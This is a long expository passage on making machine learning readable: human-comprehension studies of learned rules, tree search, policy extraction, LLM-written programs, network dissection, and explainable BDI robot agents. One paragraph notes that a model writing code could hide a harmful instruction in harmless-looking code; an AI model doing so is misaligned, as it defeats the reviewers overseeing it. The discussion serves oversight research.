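Muggleton and colleagues ran two experiments. The first involved 78 cognitive science students in Osnabrück who had taken a course in Prolog, a language in which programs consist of logical rules. Each student read four short programs about family relationships and answered seven questions about each. Some students saw the words "mother" and "father" in the rules, and others saw the labels q1 and q2.

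Familiar names made the programs easier to understand, while shortening the programs helped much less. The program for "great-grandparent" takes eight rules in full, but only three if it first defines a helper concept equivalent to "parent". The short version brought only a marginal gain in understanding, and only when the students saw meaningless labels and had not yet tried to name the program.

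The program for "ancestor" was the hardest, although it has only four rules. Of the 78 students, 32 worked out what it meant, compared with 54 for "great-grandparent". The program refers to itself, since an ancestor is a parent or a parent of an ancestor, so a reader has to keep track of repeated passes through the same lines. The students also always saw it last, so tiredness may have contributed.

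The second experiment, with 43 students, used four rules that a system called Metagol had learned from a few examples of a fictitious chemical reaction. Of the 22 students who first saw only the examples, one found the rules. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 of the seven questions correctly before reading Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. Another 21 students read the rules without working through the examples first and averaged 4.33, so practice can't explain most of the gain. This result met Michie's ultra-strong criterion, though there were only four rules and the readers already knew the language of the rules.

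In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found that learned rules can also make people worse at a task. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands and resources so that players would not recognise it. They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and compared 58 who had middling scores at the start. Half practised on example positions alone, while the other half also received explanations, in words and pictures, of a strategy that a program had learned.

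The explanations helped with positions that players could win in two moves (p = 0.028, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 times in 100). They made no difference for positions that players could win in one move, and players who received them got worse at positions that took three moves to win (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues suggest that a useful explanation must fit a "cognitive window", meaning that it must be short enough to learn and that applying it must take less effort than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses. When players described their own strategies, the online workers rarely used more than two clauses and a group of students rarely more than four. Players who remember only part of a rule may do worse than players who simply look at the board.

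These were small groups. A trial with 13 students showed no significant effect, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had no consistent result. The players also had to rely on memory, so an operator who learned a machine's rules on a training course six months ago might run the same risk, but a reviewer with a printout does not.

Later studies looked at how to present the rules. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found that people understood more when they studied concepts in order of increasing complexity. In a 2025 trial by Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, language models translated learned programs for finding faults in electrical circuits into plain English. Three language models, two of which had helped to write the texts, rated these texts above the hand-made templates of earlier studies. Yet people who studied the new texts did no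 better than people who had only examples. Short explanations by human experts helped only the learners who had started out stronger.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found a similar gap for explanations that highlight the parts of an input that influenced the output. The researchers used a simulated classifier so that they knew exactly how correct each explanation was. More correct explanations did not necessarily make people better at predicting the classifier's output. In both studies, a measure taken without human readers failed to predict what people would learn.

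### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tried to find out what a developer should simplify first. They wrote sets of if-then rules that recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so that participants could not use prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions.

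New concepts slowed people down most. For example, a rule set might define a word for "rainy and grumpy" and use it in later lines. Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each extra line added about one. Repeating a condition in several lines had no significant effect.

People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept wherever it occurred than when they defined it once and used its name. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. Programmers, too, learn to move repeated code into named functions. Lage and colleagues suggest that the extra definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, in which case a better layout could remove the effect.

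None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably slowed them down instead. But people were slower and made more mistakes when they had to say whether a change in the input would alter the result than when they had to work out a result from scratch. This matters for safety because reviewers often ask "what if" questions, such as what happens if the load is heavier or the sensor reads zero.

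### When a clear model hides its mistakes

Someone can understand a model well and still fail to notice that it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its output. All versions predicted the same prices for typical apartments.

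People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all the weights of the eight-feature model were the worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. But understanding the simple model did not lead people to use it better. On typical apartments, they deviated from its predictions about as much as people using the eight-feature model with hidden weights did, although they would have done better to follow it.

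Both versions of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in a third, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. The effect returned in the fourth experiment, except among people who also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms.

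Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the apartment. They recommend flagging unusual cases, asking users for their own judgement first and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. The participants were members of the public and the model was a formula, so the results may not carry over to engineers or to decision trees. Still, a robot operator watching a screen full of thresholds is in a similar position, with much less time.

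### What reading is good for

The researchers were looking for a flaw in the model and found the bathroom problem by reading its two weights. They saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments to exploit this, which they note would have been harder with a black box. The same weights distracted people who were trying to price an apartment.

Weld and Bansal describe a medical case in which reading a learned model may have prevented deaths. Caruana and colleagues trained a model to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. It added up 56 components, each of which a doctor could view as a graph of one or two features. One graph showed that a history of asthma lowered the risk, which no doctor would believe. This pattern probably arose because patients with asthma had received quick, aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide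 who needed treatment might have turned away people in great danger. Testing had not revealed the problem because the test data contained the same pattern, so the model scored well. After seeing the graph, experts could set the asthma term to zero or add a feature for recent treatment by a lung specialist.

Reading therefore seems most useful before a system goes into service, when someone who knows the field has time to look for rules that make no sense. It can reveal mistakes that the model learned from its data, which tests on the same data will miss. There is much less evidence that reading helps people catch errors during operation, and the apartment experiments suggest that it can make errors harder to catch. None of the experiments in this section tested safety engineers on a real controller, so the evidence that reading would help certifiers comes more from examples like the asthma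 graph than from trials.

### Do names matter more than size?

For small models, familiar concepts probably help readers more than brevity does. Familiar words helped the students in Osnabrück more reliably than shorter programs did, and one new concept slowed Lage's readers as much as five or six extra lines. The pneumonia model had 56 components, far more than anyone can keep in mind, but a doctor could check each one because it concerned something familiar, such as age or asthma.

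The name has to refer to something the reader already knows. Readers can draw on what they know about mothers and asthma, but they have to learn what a newly coined word means. This may be why names helped in Osnabrück and slowed people down in Lage's experiments.

A good concept can also shorten the reasoning. In noughts and crosses, one way to win in two moves is to look ahead for a move that leaves the opponent unable to win at once or to stop you from winning next turn. The program that Ai and colleagues used had the concept of a "pair", two marks in a line with the third square empty. Its rule was to choose a move that gives you two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, which a player can check by looking at the board. Ai and colleagues calculated that the rule using pairs takes less mental effort, but they did not compare the two rules in tests with people.

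Names stop helping once a learned algorithm is large enough. A reviewer could understand every test in a decision tree with a million leaves and still not know what the tree does. Muggleton and colleagues varied names and length together, but only for programs of up to eight rules, so their experiment can't show at what size names stop helping.

A small model can also be unreadable because its inputs don't correspond to anything people have names for. Suppose the warehouse team replaced the distance sensor with a camera and trained a tree of depth 4 directly on the pixels. One of its tests might be whether pixel 4,017 is brighter than 112. The tree would have at most 16 leaves and would do well on every count of size that developers use. An engineer could work out its answer to any image by hand, but she would have no idea what the tests were detecting. To make the tree readable, the team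 would first have to turn the pixels into quantities that have names, such as the distance to the nearest person.

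## How can a learned system be turned into readable code?

Engineers have four main ways to get readable code out of machine learning. They can search only among models small enough to read, copy a trained network's behavior into a decision tree or a program, have a language model write the program, or analyze a trained network to work out what it computes. Usually the readable code then replaces the network and controls the robot directly, so nobody has to check that it describes the network faithfully. The code can still be wrong or too hard to follow.

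### Searching only among small models

Demirović gives an example from cancer research. Researchers trained a boosted ensemble, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, to predict whether a mutation in a human protein is dangerous or benign. Its F1-score was around 93%, which means that most of the mutations it flagged were dangerous and that it flagged most of the dangerous ones. On the same data, STreeD, a program from Demirović's group, found a single decision tree with three tests that scored about as well.

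The researchers had tried single trees and found them unsatisfactory, largely because their method was based on CART, an algorithm from the 1980s. CART picks the one test that best separates the data, splits the data with it, then repeats the process on each part without revising earlier choices. It can therefore miss tests that are useful only in combination.

Suppose the warehouse robot had two load scales and an engineer wanted a tree that reports a fault when the scales disagree about whether the load is heavy. She has 100 records, 25 for each of the four combinations of readings. A tree that tests one scale and then the other makes no errors. But testing either scale alone leaves 50 errors, as many as guessing, so neither test looks useful as a first step, and CART may start with an irrelevant input that happens to look slightly better.

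STreeD avoids this by searching every small tree. Let *T*(*D*, *d*) be the smallest number of errors that any tree of depth *d* can make on the data *D*. At depth 0 the tree can only give everyone the same answer, so it gets the smaller class wrong:

*T*(*D*, 0) = min(positives in *D*, negatives in *D*)

At greater depths, the program tries each possible test *f*, which splits the data into the records that pass and the records that fail, and solves the same problem for each part:

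*T*(*D*, *d*) = min over *f* of [*T*(records that pass *f*, *d* − 1) + *T*(records that fail *f*, *d* − 1)]

For the two scales, this gives 50 errors at depth 0, 50 at depth 1 and none at depth 2.

The formula is fast because the two sides of a split don't affect each other. With 100 candidate tests, there are 100 trillion ways to fill the seven positions in a full tree of depth 3, but the formula needs only about 4 million evaluations of a single test. Each further level multiplies the work by about 200, so the method works best for shallow trees, which are also the ones people can read. Programs also store results they will need again and skip branches that can't beat the best tree so far. According to Demirović, searches that took hours a few years ago now take seconds.

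An exhaustive search is also useful when it fails. If the best tree of depth 4 isn't good enough, no other tree of that depth built from those tests will be, so engineers need other inputs, a deeper tree or a different kind of model. When a neural network performs poorly, they can't tell whether the task is impossible or the training went badly. But the guarantee covers only the training data, and an expert still has to check that the tests make medical sense. Demirović acknowledges that much larger trees grown by the old methods are sometimes more accurate.

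The same approach can produce controllers. In the cart-pole, a standard test problem, a controller must keep a pole upright on a cart by nudging the cart left or right. The search needs only a simulator. It tries a tree, records the states that the cart and pole pass through, and uses them to rule out other trees that would have behaved identically. It finds the best tree for the starting positions the engineers supplied. The method requires a system that always responds to an action in the same way, so it doesn't apply to a warehouse full of people.

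*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) searches among short programs instead of trees. The task is to order the jobs on a factory's machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. At each step, the program picks one of five rules of thumb that factories already use, such as doing the shortest operation first. It chooses by weighting and adding up five named quantities, such as the share of machines that are free. The search changes the program's structure at random, tunes the weights and keeps the best version. Programs can have at most four levels of conditions.

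On all 16 sets of benchmark problems, these programs beat all five rules and a neural network that had learned to choose among them. On the largest set, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, their schedules were on average 1.0% longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.1% for the network. But neural methods that weren't limited to the five rules did better on 13 of the 16 sets. Hu and colleagues also trained a new program for each problem, so people at a factory using this method would have to keep reading new programs.

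One of their programs first compares a weighted sum with zero. In that sum, the share of free machines has a weight of −0.84 and the balance of the shortest remaining operations has a weight of −1.84. An operator could work out which rule the program will choose, but would find it much harder to say why the second weight should be about twice the first.

### Copying a trained network

If a direct search would take too long, or training a network is easier, engineers can train the network first and use it as a teacher for a readable model. The obvious method, fitting a decision tree to recordings of what the teacher does, often goes wrong because a small mistake by the tree can put the robot in a situation the teacher never got into, and the recordings don't show what to do there.

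Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this problem in an algorithm called VIPER. It repeats five steps:

1. Run the student and record the situations it gets into. In the first round there is no student yet, so the teacher runs instead.
2. Look up what the teacher would do in each of these situations and add the answers to a growing collection.
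3. Weight each situation by how much a mistake there could cost.
4. Draw a training set from the collection, picking situations with large weights more often.
5. Fit a new tree to the training set with CART.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER returns the tree that performed best.

The first two steps come from an older algorithm, DAGGER. The weights are new, and they rely on the teacher's estimates of future reward. For a situation *s*, let *V*(*s*) be the total reward the teacher expects if it carries on as usual, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) the total if it takes action *a* first and then carries on as usual. The weight is

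*V*(*s*) − min over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*),

which is what the worst available action would cost. If the warehouse robot is 9 metres from the nearest obstacle, braking for a tenth of a second costs almost nothing and the weight is tiny. If it is 1.25 metres away at full speed, failing to brake means a collision and the weight is large.

Counting disagreements with the teacher can be very misleading without such weights. Bastani and colleagues construct a game in which one student disagrees with the teacher in only one situation and earns nothing, while another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward.

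*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* tests VIPER on four tasks, including Atari Pong, a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent, and the half-cheetah, a simulated running animal. For Atari Pong, the decision trees received measurements such as the ball's position and speed, not the picture on the screen.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Score of tree and network | What a computer proved about the tree | Time |
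|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 and 21 (the maximum) | How far the measurements can shift before the action changes, for five situations | Under 3 seconds each |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 and 250 (the maximum) | It never misses the ball, after a repair | Under 5 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 and 200 (the maximum) | The pole stays up for ten steps, in a simplified model of the physics | 1.5 seconds |
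| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 and 4,189 | Nothing | None |

VIPER's weights made the trees much smaller. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, about ten times as many as VIPER. Running the same check on a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the five situations, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour.

The repair in toy Pong shows why engineers have to verify the copy itself. The tree scored perfectly in 50 test games, but the proof program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network handled that position correctly, so the copying had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues found the part of the tree responsible and added one test at the top that chose a safer action, after which the proof succeeded. They point out that the network may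 have had other faults, which they had no way of finding.

VIPER's trees are easier to verify than to read. A tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests, so a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each needs over an hour, and the half-cheetah tree would take more than 13 hours. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER for producing trees that are so hard to read. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER also doesn't find the best balance between size and performance, which is unsurprising because it relies on CART. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that if no tree of reasonable size can approximate the teacher, the copy will perform badly however carefully engineers train it.

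### Copying into programs and logical rules

A program can sometimes express in one line what would take a decision tree hundreds of tests. In 2018, Verma and colleagues created a short program that imitates a neural network trained to drive a simulated racing car. The program switches between simple formulas that set the accelerator according to how far the engine speed is from a target, how long it has been off target and how quickly it is changing. A year later, they changed the training to keep the network's behaviour close to what a program could express.

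These programs seemed to have an advantage beyond readability, because they could finish laps on unfamiliar tracks where the networks crashed. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. On one training track, a lap took the program 61 seconds and the network 54. They retrained networks with a reward that put less emphasis on speed. Many failed to learn the training track, but about three-quarters of the 13 that learned that track could also complete a new one. In a separate test with another training track, all four networks that learned it completed both new tracks.

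Tests with a robot that moves around a grid gave a similar result. Once a simple network received the same few observations as the programs, it got full marks on four of five tasks when the grid grew to 100 by 100 squares, while the programs got full marks on two. A controller therefore won't necessarily cope better with new conditions just because it is a program. Rajabpour and colleagues suggest that programs may have an advantage on tasks that need structured memory, such as a stack of items to deal with in reverse order, but they leave this for future tests.

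Another option is to build the network so that it is easy to translate. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) uses two layers of units. The first layer learns to act as logical ANDs and the second as logical ORs. Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. Suppose an AND unit has *n* inputs, each with a weight of 6, and adds a constant of 6 − 6*n*. If every input is true, the total is 6*n* + 6 − 6*n* = 6, which counts as true. If one is false, the total falls by 12 to −6, which counts as false. An OR unit uses the constant 6*n* − 6, so one true input is enough to make the result true.

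The weights can take any value during training. Afterwards, the program deletes connections that make no difference and rounds each remaining weight to −6, 0 or 6. Each unit then corresponds exactly to a logical rule, and engineers can turn the rules back into a network.

Baugh and colleagues tested this in a simulated corridor with three doors. Of 32 training runs, 26 learned to reach the end, and 25 of these produced a logic program that worked. They then changed the task so that the agent had to operate the goal square instead of walking onto it. An ordinary network trained on the old task failed without retraining. Baugh and colleagues edited the rules by hand and put them back into their own network, which then finished in the fewest possible steps.

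The rounding can also change what the system does. In the run that failed, a unit had three inputs with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. Rounding made them equally important, and the rules then produced two actions at once. In the card game blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.2% to 40.8% when Baugh and colleagues extracted the rules. In a taxi simulation, the processed networks failed to finish from an average of about three of the 300 starting positions. That failure rate may be acceptable in a game, but a warehouse robot would need further checks.

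The rules are also less readable than they look. Under one of them, the agent turns right if a_5 and a_8 are true. The network learned these two concepts on its own, and a reader has to look up which squares of the grid each one depends on. Their names are like the labels q1 and q2 that slowed down the students in Osnabrück.

### Having a language model write the program

Language models can write code with meaningful names and comments, without a trained network to copy. In December 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published FunSearch, which combines a language model with an automatic scorer. The model writes variations on the best programs so far, the scorer runs them, and the best new ones become the starting point for the next round. The team reported that the resulting programs tended to be interpretable.

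Herrmann and Pallez (2025) tested this in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. In the version of bin packing they studied, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each into a bin without knowing what will come next, using as few bins as possible. A common rule, "best fit", puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it. FunSearch had found programs that did better than best fit on two mixes of item sizes.

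The clearer program was a list of 11 conditions for bins that hold 150 units and items of 20 to 100. Herrmann and Pallez worked out that it follows a simple rule. If an item would leave 7 units or less in some bin, the program uses the bin with the tightest fit. Otherwise it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. This avoids leaving gaps, such as 15 units, that are too small for any item. Ten of the program's lines never affect the result. It used about 2% fewer bins than best fit, though it did worse when there were fewer than 90 items.

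The other program was only a few lines long, but they could not understand it by reading it. It gives each bin a score based on the item's size *s*, the bin's free space *b* and its capacity *c*:

(*b* − *c*)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³

The program then reverses the sign of each bin's score unless the item fits exactly, and subtracts from each score the score of the previous bin in the list. It isn't obvious why a bin's neighbour should matter. Herrmann and Pallez ran the program on 50,000 items and compared each choice with that of a known rule. They found that it usually opens a new bin rather than leave less than about 20 units of space in an old one. The number 20 doesn't appear in the code, and they had to study the program as they would have studied a black box.

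Once Herrmann and Pallez understood the idea, they wrote their own rule with two adjustable thresholds. With suitable thresholds, it slightly outperformed both programs on the mixes that FunSearch had used to develop them. They could adapt the rule to other mixes in a few minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch needs up to millions of calls to a language model. They concede that knowing something better than best fit existed may have helped them. This suggests that experts could use such programs as drafts to study and then replace with something simpler.

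AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can change whole programs instead of single functions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the same basic cycle, in which language models vary a population of programs and automatic evaluators score them. In mathematics, users mostly had AlphaEvolve develop programs that search for a solution rather than programs that state one. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to customers in July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, a Google product manager.

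Google also uses one of AlphaEvolve's programs to help decide which machines in its data centres should run which jobs. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the program had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also reported that readable code is easier for engineers to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. If jobs start to pile up, an engineer can read the program and change a line, whereas a neural network might need new data and retraining.

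### Could unreadable models write readable AI?

Some AI safety researchers want to go much further and have an opaque model write a readable program for any task people would otherwise give the model. They compare this to a mathematical proof, which people can check without trusting the mathematician. For example, a hospital could have a language model write a program that recommends treatments. Engineers could then prove that no combination of symptoms makes the program recommend more than a drug's maximum dose, which would be much harder to prove about the language model itself.

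The main attraction of replacing a network with readable code is that it should be no harder than fully explaining the network, since a full explanation could itself run as the program. A model that writes a program from scratch has more freedom, because it doesn't need to reproduce the network's method. Hand-written expert systems took specialists years to build, but a large team of AI programmers might do that work in days.

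Critics doubt that readable programs exist for the most interesting tasks. A strong chess program may value a position because of thousands of slight statistical tendencies, and "this usually works" may be the only explanation for many of them. Older rule-based systems also tended to fail on unusual cases, and longer lists of rules might fail too. One compromise is to write as much as possible in readable code and leave the rest to a small network. For example, a chess program could look ahead with an ordinary search algorithm and use a network only to judge the positions it reaches.

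People also have to be able to check the resulting code. A model could hide a harmful instruction in code that looks harmless, so reviewers would need to understand the program well enough to find it. Two experts needed several rounds of experiments to understand a few lines from FunSearch, even though that program wasn't designed to mislead them. Proof helps because it doesn't depend on the reviewer's understanding of the code, but it covers only the rules that someone thought to specify.

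### Taking the network apart

Researchers can try to find the program that a network has already learned instead of writing a new one. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and carry a few numbers forward as memory. They trained the smallest network that could do a task, such as adding two binary numbers, and looked for a regular pattern in the values of its memory. If the values fell on a grid, their method replaced them with whole numbers, recorded how each step changed them, searched for a short formula that gave the same results, and output a Python program.

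The method solved 32 of 62 such tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not solve when writing programs directly. GPT-4 solved 30 in total. But all the tasks were simple and had exact answers, and the method cannot work if a network's memory doesn't form a regular pattern.

Language models are far larger, and each unit in an ordinary one connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing almost all of the weights to be zero. Then, for each of a set of simple tasks, they removed the parts of the model that the task didn't need. One task was to end quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. In the part that remained, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later step finds the opening mark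 and copies its type to the end of the text.

For the same quality of prediction, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. Reading the circuits also helped the researchers predict mistakes. The model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging over the text so far. The researchers expected longer text to dilute the average and cause errors, and it did. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of equal ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights.

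Two publications from autumn 2026 suggest that ordinary networks may be more readable than most researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the usual view that a single neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts and so reveals little when examined alone. Cammarata estimates that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model have a single main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values as separate signals. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic found that neurons seldom contribute two unrelated concepts at the same moment.

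If these findings hold for other models, researchers could name most of a network's parts without sparse training. The network would then be more decomposable, in Lipton's sense, but still not simulatable. An engineer who could name each of a million neurons still could not follow the whole computation, just as the reviewer could not follow the million-leaf tree. So far, researchers have explained particular behaviours of large networks but have not produced programs that could replace them.

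### Tables, machines, images and language

For tabular data, the best first step is usually to search for a small tree. The columns already have names, the search is quick, and if it fails, the engineers can still train something larger. The cancer example is a single case reported by the maker of the search program, but Demirović cites several other groups that found small models matched complex ones on such data.

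Control is harder, and the difficulty depends heavily on the number of measurements. The cart-pole has four, and a tree with one test can balance it. The half-cheetah has many more, and VIPER's tree for it had almost 10,000 nodes but still didn't quite match the network. With a handful of sensors, the warehouse team could search directly for a controller, or copy a network and verify the copy. With dozens of sensors that all matter, neither method is likely to produce a controller that fits on a page.

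For images, a neural network usually converts the pixels into named quantities, and readable rules are then applied to those quantities. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026) describes a system that trains both parts together. Its network detects which simple facts hold in pictures of handwritten digits, and a list of rules maps those facts to a decision. Each new rule overrides the ones above it, so the list reads like a general principle followed by exceptions. The system starts with no rules and an untrained network. In each round it produces variants with an extra or simplified rule, trains them and selects one that has improved.

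In 150 runs on 30 sets of hidden rules, the median system ended up getting almost all answers correct. It needed much more computing than an ordinary network would have, and the digits were far simpler than a camera's view of a warehouse. The network that reads the digits also remains a black box. If a similar network in a warehouse robot mistakes a person for a pallet, the robot will do the wrong thing even though its rules are clear.

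No method yet produces a readable program that can do everything a language model can, but researchers have made progress on narrow behaviours. *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a Stanford course project, trains one model to write programs that imitate another model, and rewards it according to how many unseen test cases the program gets right. The project started with targets whose correct programs were already known, so that the answers could be checked, and then moved on to real language models. Such a program may help explain how a model does one task, but it describes only the model's outward behaviour and could match it by a different method.

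*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. The paper treats these programs as hypotheses about how the players decide, because a program can predict a player's moves without working the way the player does.

### When nobody can follow the code

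Evolved programs tend to collect irrelevant parts. *EvoSpeak* (2025) describes this growth, known as bloat, in scheduling rules. Harmless extra code doesn't lower a program's score, so the search doesn't select against it. The ten useless lines in FunSearch's clearer program are a mild case. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that AlphaEvolve can produce programs with hundreds of lines and complex logic. Such a program may be unreadable as a whole even if each line is readable.

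Developers can limit program length or restrict the search to forms that specialists recognise, as Hu and colleagues did with their five scheduling rules. They can also give up a little performance for simplicity. The rock-paper-scissors researchers ranked AlphaEvolve's programs by both accuracy and simplicity, then studied the simplest one that still predicted the players well rather than the most accurate one.

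Other tools help people work with the code they get. *EvoSpeak* uses a language model to translate evolved formulas into plain English and suggest simpler versions. The translation may help a reader get started, but she then depends on it being right. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) lets people watch the search as it happens. Its interface shows how the programs develop, explains and compares individual ones, and lets users suggest ideas, merge two programs or ban an approach. An engineer could use it to ban an approach she can't follow before the final program depends on it.

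A length limit would not have excluded FunSearch's more obscure program, which had only a few lines. A better check is to give the code to the people who will be responsible for it and test them as Muggleton and colleagues tested their students.

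## How can a decision be traced when some of its steps are black boxes?

Engineers can use a neural network to turn a robot's camera images into facts such as "person ahead", and a program with explicit rules to choose the action. An investigator can then trace the robot's decision to brake back to the fact that triggered it, though not how the network derived that fact from the pixels.

Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends that safety-critical systems use rules for high-level decisions and neural networks only for tasks like recognising objects, because engineers can inspect and verify the rules. Engineers should also design the system so that a network's mistake doesn't spread to the robot's overall behaviour. The drawback is that somebody has to write the rules, and some problems are hard to put into rules.

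### From readings to named facts

Sensors and networks produce numbers, which have to be converted into facts before rules can use them. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) uses a separate component, called an abstraction engine, for this conversion. For example, a satellite's control system might report that the fuel pressure in a thruster is 65.3. The decision-making program needs only one fact, whether the thruster is broken, and the abstraction engine derives it from the reading. The engine also turns the program's orders into instructions for the control system.

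Suppose the warehouse robot has a camera and a design of this kind. The record of one decision might look like this:

1. The camera network receives an image and gives a probability of 0.93 that it shows a person.
2. The abstraction engine adds the fact "person ahead", because 0.93 is above its threshold of 0.5.
3. The decision program finds a rule that applies when a person is ahead and the robot is moving.
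4. The program orders the brakes on.

Only the first step is opaque. A reviewer who thinks the 0.5 threshold is too high can find it and change it without retraining the network.

### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

Dennis and colleagues use a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent as the decision program. Its beliefs are the statements about itself and its surroundings that it currently treats as true, though they may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. These terms come from the philosophy of human action, but using them doesn't imply that the program has a mind. Each belief is an entry in a list that an engineer can print out.

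The programmer also writes a set of plans. In Gwendolen, the programming language that Dennis and colleagues use, each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is an event, such as a new belief or goal. The guard is a condition that the agent's beliefs must meet before the agent can use the plan, and the body lists what the agent then does. A plan for the warehouse robot could have the new belief "person ahead" as its trigger, "I am moving" as its guard and "brake" as its body.

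One of their examples is a cruise control for cars. The agent's goal is to reach the speed limit, and its plan is to accelerate. The guard requires the agent to believe that the gap to the car in front is safe and to have no belief that the driver is pressing either pedal. If the agent loses the belief that the gap is safe, another plan applies the brakes. Because the guard requires a belief that the gap is safe, a car with no information about the gap doesn't accelerate. It would speed up if the rule were to accelerate unless the agent believed the gap was unsafe.

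### A rover in a nuclear store

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) shows how such an agent could answer questions. Its example is a wheeled rover in a building that stores low-level radioactive waste in steel drums. The rover drives between fixed points, takes a radiation reading at each, keeps a set distance from the drums and avoids areas of high radiation if it can.

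The BDI agent and a component called the Explainer form the rover's Central Executive, and every other component must send its information there. Two components may also exchange information directly, but only if the Central Executive receives it at the same time. The Explainer stores the raw sensor data, the beliefs the agent derived from them, the plan the agent chose, and the reasons for that choice.

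Suppose the rover is driving from point A to point B when its sensors indicate an obstacle. The agent adds the belief that there is an obstacle ahead and drives to point C instead. The operator asks, "Why did you go to C instead of B?" The Explainer looks up the change of plan and the belief behind it, and answers that the sensors showed an obstacle between A and B and that the rover must not hit obstacles. It could also show the operator the image so that she can check whether there was an obstacle or only a shadow, which she can't determine from the agent's reasoning alone.

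A nuclear inspector may be more interested in which orders the rover will reject. Suppose she asks, "Why can't you go to X?", where X is a point too close to a drum. There is no past event to look up, so the Explainer passes the order to the agent as a dry run. The agent fails to find a plan, and the Explainer explains that, according to the map, X is closer to a drum than the rules allow. The inspector could ask many such questions in a simulation before anyone connects the software to a real rover. But each answer covers only one order and the agent's beliefs at that moment. If the map shows a drum in the wrong place, the rover may accept an order it should reject.

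Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system when they described it, and the dry run would probably require changes to how existing agents choose their plans. They also want the answers to depend on who is asking. An operator in an emergency should get fewer details, because reading a long answer could take time she needs to act. The evidence on what people want to hear is limited. Two studies they cite, with 30 and 38 participants, found that people often prefer explanations that mention an action's goal, but in one of them those explanations were also longer and more detailed than the alternatives.

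### Proving what an agent does with its beliefs

Because the decision program is explicit, a computer can prove things about it even if the camera network is a black box. The obvious thing to prove is that nothing bad ever happens. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this is

□ ¬bad

where □ means "at every moment from now on" and ¬ means "not". To prove it for the warehouse robot, engineers would need a mathematical model of the floor, the brakes, the racks and the people walking about. Any such model rests on simplifications, which are easy to overlook once they are buried in it.

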